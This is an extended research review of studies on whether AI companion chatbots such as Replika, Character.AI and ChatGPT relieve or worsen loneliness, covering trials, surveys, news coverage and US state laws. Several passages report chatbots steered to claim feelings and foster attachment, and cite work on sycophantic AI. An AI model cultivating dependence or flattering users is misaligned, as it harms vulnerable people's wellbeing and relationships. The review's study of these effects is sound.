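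The researchers said their results do not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, pointed out that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that a companion might do more for isolated older adults. There is little evidence so far on whether it would. A review, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled three randomised trials of chatbots and robots with a total of 190 participants. The estimated effect was a fall in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, which is consistent with either a large benefit or serious harm.

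*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, which, unlike Jessie and Sam, is a product that people can download. The researchers assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, which the researchers measured four times with the 20-question UCLA scale. They also did not differ on a social health scale that covers friendships, family relationships and belonging.

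The one difference was that on days 7 and 14, the Replika group felt a stronger need for someone to talk to, for support and for company, averaging about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 compared with 1.5 in the word-game group. The difference had gone by day 21, and the researchers made enough comparisons that it might be due to chance. But if companions satisfied people's need for company, this need should have gone down. Talking to a bot may have reminded people of what they were missing, or it may just have got them thinking about conversation.

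Four weeks after the study, only 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it at all, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. The researchers had told people not to share sensitive information with Replika, which may have made it harder to confide in.

A trial in China found a clear benefit over a much longer period. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned half of 120 college students with severe loneliness to use Replika. The others had the usual campus support, such as counselling services and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. It also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations.

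This trial is the closest match to the Aalto study in product and length, so its result, which points in the opposite direction, deserves some weight but also caution. The Replika group followed a detailed plan that included regularly sharing their feelings, completing psychological assessments and getting help with coursework, and some of the benefit could have come from following a plan. The students presumably knew which group was getting the new treatment, and Hedrih warns that this may have affected their answers. Hedrih's article also gives the direction of the differences but not their size.

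### Comparing one chatbot with another

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial that people often cite as evidence that chatbots make users lonelier. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and subject (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). They measured loneliness with an eight-question scale scored from 1 to 4.

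On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The assigned conditions made very little difference to loneliness. Compared with text, the neutral voice lowered it by 0.04 (p = 0.005) and the expressive voice by 0.03 (p = 0.02). People given personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, ended up 0.03 lonelier than those who chose their own topics (p = 0.02). These effects are tiny whether the units are points on the scale or standard deviations.

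The researchers adjusted even these estimates for how long people chatted each day, so they are not quite pure comparisons of randomly assigned groups. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people assigned text averaged 4.4, so the assignment partly determined how long they chatted. If longer use does make people lonelier, adjusting for it makes voice look better than it is.

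The finding that attracted most attention is a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month (0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), after allowing for their scores at the start. But nobody assigned them to spend more time, so, as in a survey, something else could explain the link. For example, someone whose closest friend has just moved abroad may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

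In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a companion. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to make its replies warmer, or subtracted to make them colder. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the relationship. At the other, it was formal and distant. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of five settings. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

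Kirk and colleagues combined an eight-question UCLA scale with questions about contact with friends and family into a single score for social health. Average scores for users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). The narrow interval makes this much more informative than a null result from a small trial. A month with a warm chatbot probably did not change people's social health by more than a tenth of a standard deviation compared with a month with a cold one.

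Over the same month, people with the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet they enjoyed the chats less over time. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to want it more while liking it less.

This bears on the perceived-cost explanation, in which an effortless companion makes human company seem like hard work. If that happened within a month, people with warm chatbots should have ended up lonelier or less connected than people with cold ones. They didn't, but the effect may take longer. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, whose title nearly matches the explanation's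 third step. They add that studies of this length, including that one, have found little change in wellbeing. People's feelings about human company might change well before their friendships do.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once. These people are not a reliable substitute for a group without AI, because the researchers did not randomly divide people between the two trials, and differences between the trials may have causes other than chatbot use.

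### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from established users, whereas experiments that give people a chatbot show what happens to new users. Their 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers assigned them at random to stop for 14 days or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages that participants sent to ChatGPT from any device.

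Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. People in the 14-day group also had more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). They reported spending more time socialising, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change.

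Most of these people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84%, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. When participants described what had changed, about 8% mentioned asking people for things instead of AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that an assistant can displace small everyday contacts, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a widower gave up the Replika he talks to every evening. He might see more of his friends, but he would also lose something that comforts him, and users' reaction to Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023 shows how upsetting that can be.

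The results only partly fit the idea that time with AI displaces time with people. If this were the whole explanation, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no such relationship. People who had held their accounts for longer did gain more, which might mean that the habit of not asking others takes months or years to form. However, people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

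More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because the researchers paid the first group $5.71 for abstaining and the second $80. If the control participants who left were mostly busy, sociable people, the control group would look lonelier than it was. The team reweighted the data to allow for uneven dropout and got similar estimates. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable.

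Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). This is a little puzzling because, although people in that group said they were using AI less than the others, the groups did not differ significantly in use among those who shared their ChatGPT records. If the effect is real, it may have come from friendships that people resumed during those 14 days. Only 442 of the 625 people answered this survey, so uneven dropout is a greater concern here than in the main result.

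### Why the results differ

The trials' results conflict less than their headlines. The next table lists the main comparisons and shows the effect of having the chatbot relative to the alternative in each.

| Chatbot | Alternative | Length | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessie | Answering daily questions | 7 days | Lower straight after chats |
| Sam | One-sentence journal | 14 days | About the same |
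| Sam | Texting a fellow student | 14 days | Fell less |
| Replika | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
| Warm chatbot | Cold chatbot | 4 weeks | No discernible difference |
| ChatGPT by voice | ChatGPT by text | 4 weeks | Very slightly lower |
| Replika with a support plan | Usual campus support | 5 months | Lower |
| AI assistants as usual | Two weeks without them | 14 days | Slightly higher |

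The effect of an AI companion on loneliness depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's loneliness is 50 after an evening alone, 45 after an evening with a companion and 35 after an evening with a friend. The companion leaves them 5 points less lonely than being alone would, but 10 points lonelier than seeing the friend would. A trial could correctly find either result, depending on which alternative the researchers chose. In ordinary life the alternative depends on who else is available, so the same app could help a housebound man and harm a student in a busy hall of residence.

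The timing of the questions explains most of the apparent conflict between De Freitas and colleagues and the British Columbia team. Jessie lowered loneliness and Sam improved students' moods minutes after a chat. The disappointing result for Sam came from a questionnaire on day 15, and Jessie's users also seem to have returned to their usual level of loneliness by the next day.

Jessie, Sam and the steered chatbot also differed from commercial companions. They were research tools that did not offer paid romance or send selfies, and participants knew the relationship would end on a fixed date. Commercial companions may relieve loneliness more, keep people away from their friends more, or both. Most of the trials also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

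The volunteers were mostly unlike the people in the Aalto study. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day on ChatGPT. People who are paid to take part are unlikely to cancel social plans to use a chatbot. Replika users on Reddit chose the app, often because they wanted a friend or partner, and some talk to it for hours. Chinese students with severe loneliness had more to gain than the average online worker, which may be one reason Lu and Guo found a benefit and Guingrich and Graziano did not.

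Finally, friendships can take months to fade after a person stops returning calls. The longest of these trials lasted five months, while the Aalto analysis covers a year after the start date. A slow harm could therefore appear in the Reddit data but in none of these trials. In a longer trial, though, people might also get bored and delete the app.

A year-long experiment need not force a companion on anyone. Researchers could find people who are already thinking about trying Replika and offer a random half of them a free subscription. Suppose that 80% of those with the offer use the app and 30% of the others sign up anyway. If the whole group with the offer ends the year 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than the whole group without it, the estimated effect on the people whose use depended on the offer is:

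$$\frac{0.05}{0.80 - 0.30} = 0.10$$

This works only if the offer affects loneliness only through the app, and measuring so small an effect would take thousands of participants. But everyone would remain free to use the app or not, which would answer much of Yuan and colleagues' objection.

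## What surveys of users have found

Unlike most of the randomised experiments, surveys can include people who chose a chatbot for their own reasons and have used it for more than a few weeks. But most surveys collect answers from each person only once, so they can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

### Following the same people for a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn partly solved this problem by surveying the same adults four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey, but only 979 completed all four. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Their average age was 40.

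The researchers asked how often people had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same months and completed a broader measure of social connection.

With repeated surveys, researchers can test whether a change in chatbot use tends to come before a change in loneliness, or the reverse. In the within-person version of this lagged analysis, they measure everyone against their own average. Let $L$ be loneliness and $C$ be chatbot use, each counted as the distance from a person's usual level, and let $t$ be the number of the survey:

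$$L_t = a\,L_{t-1} + b\,C_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

$$C_t = c\,C_{t-1} + d\,L_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

If $b$ is positive, people who use chatbots more than usual tend to be lonelier than usual at the next survey. If $d$ is positive, people who are lonelier than usual tend to use chatbots more at the next survey. The numbers $a$ and $c$ account for moods and habits that carry over from one survey to the next.

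Suppose a woman normally chats with a bot two days a month and rates her isolation at 3 out of 7. In May she reports six days of chatting and rates her isolation at 4. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1 (both invented), her predicted isolation in September is 0.6 points above her usual 3. Of that, 0.2 carries over from her higher isolation in May, and 0.4 comes from the four extra days of chatting. A man who chats every night and always rates his isolation at 6 has no influence on $b$, because he never departs from his own average. So a lasting trait such as shyness can't produce the result just by making some people both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

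Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness:

| What came first | Followed four months later by | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More loneliness | More social chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| More social chatbot use | More loneliness | Yes | No significant link |

The results for emotional isolation fit the cycle that Yuan and colleagues proposed, in which lonely people turn to an AI companion and become lonelier. The abstract of *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* gives no coefficients, so it does not show whether people would notice the effect in their lives. Dunn expects the changes "to be relatively subtle".

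She also told the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the measures differ because a few months of chatbot use are more likely to affect how isolated people feel than their more stable view of themselves. That is plausible, but answers to a single question are also noisier than scores on a longer scale. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions. Some coverage was less careful. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that people who used chatbots more tended to feel "more isolated and less socially connected", although the link with social connection was not significant.

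A lagged analysis also cannot rule out causes that change during the year. Someone who is slowly falling out with a close friend might ask ChatGPT for advice in spring and feel isolated by autumn. The advice would then appear to have caused the isolation. Folk and Dunn allowed for major events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, but gradual changes like this are harder to list in a questionnaire.

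One of their results counts somewhat against one possible explanation of the Aalto findings, that people take up chatbots because of a crisis. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. However, someone who downloads Replika the week after a breakup would probably report both in the same survey, so a four-month lag would miss the link. Asking a chatbot for advice on a life decision is also a much smaller step than taking up Replika.

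This is the best survey evidence that using social chatbots can make people lonelier. Zhao and colleagues' result is in the same direction, as they found slightly less loneliness after a randomised break from AI. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer, because that pattern appeared with both measures.

### Companionship on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, half of whom had done so for more than a year. Of those surveyed, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages, so the researchers could compare what people said about their chatbots with how they used them.

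Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% described their favourite chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' language models classed as companionship. Role-play explains some of this, since a person can write a love scene with a fictional character without wanting a partner. Still, a survey that relies on people's stated reasons will miss many who use chatbots for company.

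By all three measures, people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. Those who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 lower than other users (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). This is probably about half a point on the well-being questionnaire. Although the coefficients are labelled standardised, the model's baseline of 4.57 makes sense only if well-being is in its original units.

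Only one of the questionnaire's six questions was about loneliness. The others covered life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, social support and belonging. The researchers averaged all six, so companionship users could have scored lower mainly because they were less satisfied with their lives.

The 0.48 difference also compares companionship users with people who used chatbots equally intensively for other reasons. More intensive users had higher well-being overall. This may be partly because the intensity scale included emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent, so someone who is enthusiastic about most things would score high on it. When the researchers accounted for the size of people's social networks instead of intensity, the difference shrank to 0.22 and was only just significant (p = 0.046).

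#### Disclosure

Confiding in other people usually goes with better well-being. Among those who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, the people who were most willing to confide in chatbots had the lowest well-being. The researchers estimated this with an interaction term, which allows the difference between companionship users and others to vary with disclosure. If $s$ is the number of standard deviations by which someone's disclosure exceeds the average, the estimated difference in well-being is:

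$$-0.28 - 0.38\,s$$

At average disclosure, companionship users score 0.28 lower on well-being than other users. They score 0.66 lower when disclosure is one standard deviation above average, and 0.10 higher, which is close to no difference, when it is one standard deviation below. So the lower well-being is concentrated among companionship users who confide a lot.

This result is tentative because only about 133 people chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, and the interaction was not significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

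Unhappy people may also have more to confide. In the chats where people disclosed most, the main subjects included emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18%) and substance use (17.5%). One person described being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". Telling the chatbot about this is unlikely to have caused the unhappiness. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's response matters too. They told Stanford HAI, for its article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, that chatbots can't share personal experiences in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations.

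#### Small social networks

People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Those whose network of confidants was one standard deviation larger were about 3 percentage points less likely to do so. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to use chatbots this way.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use has a more favorable link with well-being among people with small social networks, as would be expected if companions made up for missing friends. They conclude that network size makes no meaningful difference to this link, but their estimate of 0.07 has a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28, so a modest difference remains possible.

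The researchers found that having a large social network was associated with a smaller gain in well-being among people who used chatbots intensively than among those who used them less. They interpret this as consistent with the idea that heavy use weakens the benefits of friendship. The same result can also support a more favourable reading, that intensive use helps most when someone has few people to talk to. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with well-being about 0.36 higher among people with small networks and 0.14 higher among people with large ones. The regression cannot distinguish between the two readings, because a single interaction term describes both.

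#### From "influence" to association

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues released an earlier version in June 2025, titled *The Rise of AI Companions: How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*. The later title mentions only the interaction and well-being, without claiming that one influences the other. This is more accurate, because the team surveyed people once and acknowledges that lower well-being may lead people to seek companionship.

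One of the researchers, Diyi Yang, made a bolder claim in public. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) quotes Yang as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Some of the Character.AI users described becoming more withdrawn, but others described feeling less lonely. The regressions cannot support Yang's statement because they don't track anyone over time or report loneliness separately.

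### Young people in 16 countries

Gallup also surveyed people only once, so the greater loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend is just as hard to interpret. The exact sample size was 15,925, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026). In 14 of the 16 countries, the researchers did not draw their online samples at random from the population, so the figure of 33% who had used AI as a companion may not be representative. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the research.

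In the median country surveyed, 93% of young people reported having a close in-person friend. If that figure held for the whole sample, most of the 33% who used AI as a companion must have had such a friend too. Even if all of the 7% without a close friend used AI this way, they would make up only about a fifth of that group. Replacing a missing best friend therefore can't be the usual reason for using an AI companion at this age.

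Gault reported that nearly half of Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was more common than either a high or a low one. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, perhaps because they were looking for company wherever they could find it, or just because they spent more time online.

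Trends in whole populations are even harder to interpret. In Australia, YouGov found that loneliness fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026 while personal use of chatbots grew. But only 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot, and they may not be the people who became less lonely. Either a fall or a rise in loneliness over those months would be poor evidence of whether chatbots help or do harm.

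### Studies with more favourable results

Varqa Shamsi Bahar of Durham University Business School and colleagues at Cardiff and Manchester asked why some AI companions seem to relieve loneliness and others don't. Their paper in Psychology & Marketing, *AI companions and loneliness*, combines one qualitative and four quantitative studies, with 1,447 British and American participants in total. According to ResponseSource's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, a press release about the paper, people were less lonely when they saw their companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive. The researchers call this quality "synthetic mindfulness".

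They propose that it works because an attentive companion makes people feel accepted, which gives them a sense of belonging, and worthy of attention, which raises their self-esteem. This fits the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which a caring chatbot made people feel more heard.

The link between belonging and loneliness is unsurprising, because a person who feels accepted and connected is almost by definition less lonely. It would be more useful to know whether the chatbot produced the sense of belonging, since someone with warm relationships may feel accepted in general and therefore judge a chatbot's replies more kindly. Comparing attentive AI companions with inattentive ones shows which kind is better, but not whether either is better than having none.

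Bahar thinks that companions may help most with loneliness caused by particular circumstances, such as moving to a new place, and that their role should be temporary. Although their paper has a favourable headline, the researchers share part of the Aalto team's concern and warn that some users may come to prefer companions to people.

In *The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*, also published in Psychology & Marketing, Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria concluded that chatbots both promote psychological well-being and reduce social well-being. Petrova (2026) describes their research in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*.

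The researchers began with public comments about Replika on Reddit, YouTube and Trustpilot. One user called Replika "the best friend I have ever had", while another said they had hardly any time left to talk to or meet friends. The researchers then asked 167 university students to read about an interaction with a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or robotic, and to imagine that they were the user. Students who read about the emotionally intelligent chatbot felt closer to it. They scored higher on psychological well-being, which includes self-esteem and purpose, and lower on social well-being, which covers community and face-to-face relationships.

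In a further experiment, 350 students were assigned to imagine either a text chat with a chatbot or an augmented-reality version in which the chatbot appears to sit in the room with them. Both effects were stronger among students who imagined the augmented-reality version.

The comments came from people who had used Replika, but the students had only read a scenario, so their answers show what they expected a chatbot to do to them. "Damaging offline connections" and "boost mental health" therefore overstate the students' results. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in social health between users of warm and cold chatbots, which suggests that the students may have overestimated the harm, at least over a month.

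### Why the effects may differ between users

An average close to zero could mean that companions have very little effect, or that they help some people and harm others. In the MIT Media Lab's survey of 404 regular companion users, the amount of use did not directly predict how lonely people were. The researchers pointed instead to neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network, and problematic use. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness.

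This is some evidence against the idea that every extra hour with a companion makes people lonelier. But if heavy use sometimes becomes problematic and problematic use makes people lonely, a model that includes both amount of use and problematic use could show no direct effect of amount, even though heavy use led to the loneliness.

The same researchers sorted users into seven profiles. Some users seemed to gain social confidence, while others risked becoming more isolated. The gain in confidence is plausible, because in an experimental study Dunn co-wrote, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it afterward. But a one-time survey can't show that a profile leads to an outcome, because people who were already confident may use the same app differently from people who were already withdrawn.

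The evidence on whether lonely people benefit most is contradictory. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. In a Stanford study of Character.AI users, using the app for companionship was associated with lower well-being, and having a small social network made no clear difference. The results may differ because the Japanese researchers looked at loneliness, while the Stanford team looked at the number of close relationships. Someone can be content with two close friends or lonely with nine. Differences between the cultures or the apps could also explain the results.

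AI companions could have opposite effects on the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that support from a chatbot may lower loneliness by reassuring students, but raise it if such easy conversations make them more anxious around people. For example, a shy student might feel better each evening but still find the next seminar harder. The researchers surveyed students three times to test both possibilities, which is better than asking only whether chatbot users are lonelier on average.

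Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. This fits the experiments, where the result depended on what chatbots were compared with. She says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who might benefit most from the company but might also be most vulnerable to further isolation.

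### Self-rated loneliness and loneliness language

In a questionnaire, researchers ask everyone the same questions, including people who would never mention loneliness in public. The three-item UCLA scale doesn't even use the word "lonely". The Aalto interviewees answered it, and Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) also used it in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, their survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Measuring loneliness language depends on people raising the subject themselves, in words that a classifier recognises.

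Reddit posts have the advantage that people write them as things happen. Folk and Dunn's participants had to sum up four months in a single rating of their isolation, and a bad week just before the survey may have affected that rating. Survey participants also know that researchers will read their answers, which may lead some to play down their loneliness.

Someone who confides in Replika every evening might also write less about loneliness on Reddit, even if they felt no better. The Character.AI chats show how much people tell a chatbot in private. If many Replika users confided in the chatbot instead of posting about loneliness, the Aalto study would have underestimated their loneliness.

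Emotional isolation is probably the closer of Folk and Dunn's two measures to loneliness language, since posts are more likely to reflect how someone has felt lately than a settled view of their relationships. It is also the one that worsened after people used chatbots more, so the two studies agree to some extent. But isolation rose in Folk and Dunn's study, while the gap in the Aalto study came mostly from a fall in loneliness language in the comparison groups.

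Researchers could check how well the measures match by asking Reddit users to answer the UCLA questions every month and comparing their scores with their posts. They would need many participants because, at the rate estimated earlier, someone who writes 500 posts and comments a year would have about one labelled as lonely every two months. That is too few to show whether the person had a good month or a bad one.

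## How the study was reported and what it implies for design and law

Aalto University described the study as "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of how AI companions affect mental health. Later in the same announcement, the researchers emphasise that they have no definitive answer on whether leaning on AI for emotional support helps or harms people. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a study that had isolated the effect of Replika would have provided much of that answer. In the paper, Yuan and colleagues both make a causal claim and admit that the study cannot establish causality, but the university repeated only the claim.

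*AI Companions*, an article on forumNordic, a site that promotes Nordic innovations, called the study "genuinely causal, long-term evidence" and described the effects on vulnerable people as "real, measurable, and lasting". The researchers followed posts for only one year after the start date and did not analyse vulnerable people separately. The article's figures for suicidal language are correct.

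Aledavood's remark that "over time, people stop reaching out" also goes further than the data, which include no measure of how often Reddit users contacted friends. forumNordic attributed the paper's two quotations about withdrawal to "one participant" and "another", although both come from the same interviewee, P9, so readers will think that at least two people had withdrawn. In *AI Friends*, a summary of an article for Forbes, Koetsier kept the word "may" for the claim that companions make loneliness worse, but stated as fact that they raise the perceived cost of human relationships and that people stop reaching out.

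The definition of the start date also changed between the paper and the news coverage. The paper's methods section defines it as a person's first post or comment in a Replika forum, while the introduction describes it more loosely as the first "self-disclosed" interaction. Aalto's announcement describes it as the time when people "first mentioned using" the companion, and forumNordic's later article as the time when they "began using the chatbot".

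The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that labels news reports about AI as incidents if harm has happened, or as hazards if it could happen. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Study Links Prolonged Use of AI Chatbot Replika to Increased Anxiety*, prolonged use "can worsen users' anxiety, depression, and social isolation". But the Reddit data do not show how long people used Replika or how isolated they were.

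Anxiety is an odd choice for the headline because the results for it were among the most mixed. For example, Replika users' posts contained less anxiety language than voice-assistant users' posts. The results for loneliness and suicidal thinking were much more consistent, but the summary omits both.

A second AI-generated passage classifies the study as an "AI Incident" because the harm is "realized (not just potential)". The OECD states that the monitor does not represent its official views, but anyone who counts incidents in the database will include the study.

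In several of these accounts, companions comfort users at first and harm them later. Koustuv Saha, one of the study's five researchers, describes the same sequence in an essay for Psychology Today, *AI Friends Can Make You Feel More Alone*. Saha writes cautiously that companions "may, over time, deepen" people's sense of disconnection, but the essay also describes users first opening up emotionally and then expressing more loneliness. The published estimates cannot show that order because the emotional words and the lonely posts come from the same twelve months. The evidence for early comfort comes from the interviews and from other researchers' experiments with short chats.

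Aalto's announcement quotes only Aledavood and Yuan, and forumNordic also quotes nobody from outside the study. Neither includes a response from Replika's maker or from an independent researcher, who might have asked why language about loneliness fell so much in the comparison groups.

Renwen Zhang, another of the five, has since co-written a paper in Nature Human Behaviour on how AI companions could deepen social inequality. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) quotes the paper's first author, Zhang Qiyang, as saying that whether the technology is beneficial or harmful "is the wrong question", and that it matters more who benefits and who bears the risks. But the article's subtitle, *AI Companions Help the Connected, Trap the Isolated*, presents a possibility as a finding. In the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, the size of people's social networks made no clear difference.

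Yuan and colleagues cautioned that the patterns they found are not diagnostic and do not imply that a companion is good or bad for any particular person. They also asked people not to treat loneliness as a defining trait of companion users, or to use group trends to justify stigma, "restrictive policy responses, or punitive moderation practices".

forumNordic nevertheless used the study to argue for mandatory safety standards, and for treating dependency on companions as a recognisable clinical risk. There may be good reasons for such standards, but this study is a weak one. The review that Dolan described found no proof of a distinct behavioural addiction. Stigma could also do harm of its own. If Yuan and colleagues are right that disapproval discourages users from reaching out, headlines that portray them as withdrawn could make the problem worse.

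### The design proposals and how far anyone has tested them

Yuan and colleagues suggest several changes to companion apps. An app could pause after a set time or number of messages and suggest a walk, a hobby or a call to a friend, pausing more often for people whose use is increasing. It could occasionally ask users how the companion fits into their social life, and show them how their emotional reliance has changed. When someone seems distressed, it could soften its replies, offer a calming exercise or direct the person to outside help.

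The researchers did not test any of these features or cite trials of them. Zhang and colleagues, the Stanford team that surveyed Character.AI users, had proposed some similar features in 2025. They suggested that future researchers develop and test designs including cues about a chatbot's limitations, systems for detecting distress, and automatic referral to qualified people.

The closest test of breaks is Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness. But payment and blocking software kept participants away from AI, which is very different from showing them a message they could dismiss. The proposal to give more breaks to people whose use is escalating also assumes that they would benefit most, but the heaviest daily users in this experiment benefited no more than anyone else.

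The week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues provides a little accidental evidence on check-ins. Loneliness fell even among people who only answered daily questions about it, but every group answered those questions, so the experiment can't establish whether they helped. Being asked whether you rely too much on a chatbot is also less pleasant than being asked how you feel.

Prompts to seek out other people can go wrong, as one did for P10, who had nobody to turn to. In the University of British Columbia trial, students who texted a fellow student assigned by the researchers became less lonely. An app that introduced lonely users to each other would be closer to what that trial tested than one that told them to call a friend.

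Yuan and colleagues also recommend calibrating how responsive a companion is, so that it supports people without making them dependent. This idea has been tested the most rigorously, in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, although the trial wasn't designed to test it. People given colder chatbots ended up less interested in having a companion than people given warmer ones, but their social health was much the same. Making a companion colder might therefore reduce attachment without much effect on loneliness, at least within a month.

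The researchers want apps to handle crises with narrow, transparent procedures and to state clearly that they are not a clinical service. They recognise that detection systems make mistakes and may miss distress in people from marginalised groups, whose language the classifiers may not capture as well. They also worry that contacting emergency services without a user's consent could stop people from confiding, while doing too little could leave users falsely believing that somebody qualified is watching. A false alarm does little harm if the app only shows a hotline number, but it might do more if the app calls the police.

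Some of the proposals conflict with the researchers' concern for privacy. The researchers recommend encryption and controls that let people delete what they have shared, but an app that charts someone's emotional reliance has to keep a record of it. P4, who didn't want anything traceable, might not welcome that record.

### What California and New York require

The study did not lead to New York's or California's law on companion chatbots. The Aalto team released its preprint in September 2025. New York lawmakers had passed their law by early May, when BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reported it. California's bill, SB 243, dates from January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*.

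The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes most smart speakers and bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Replika clearly qualifies. The next table compares SB 243, as enacted, with New York's law. The New York notice rule comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the crisis rule from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, and the penalties from Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

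| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the companion is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled, and for all known minors | For all users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | For known minors, every three hours | Not part of the notice |
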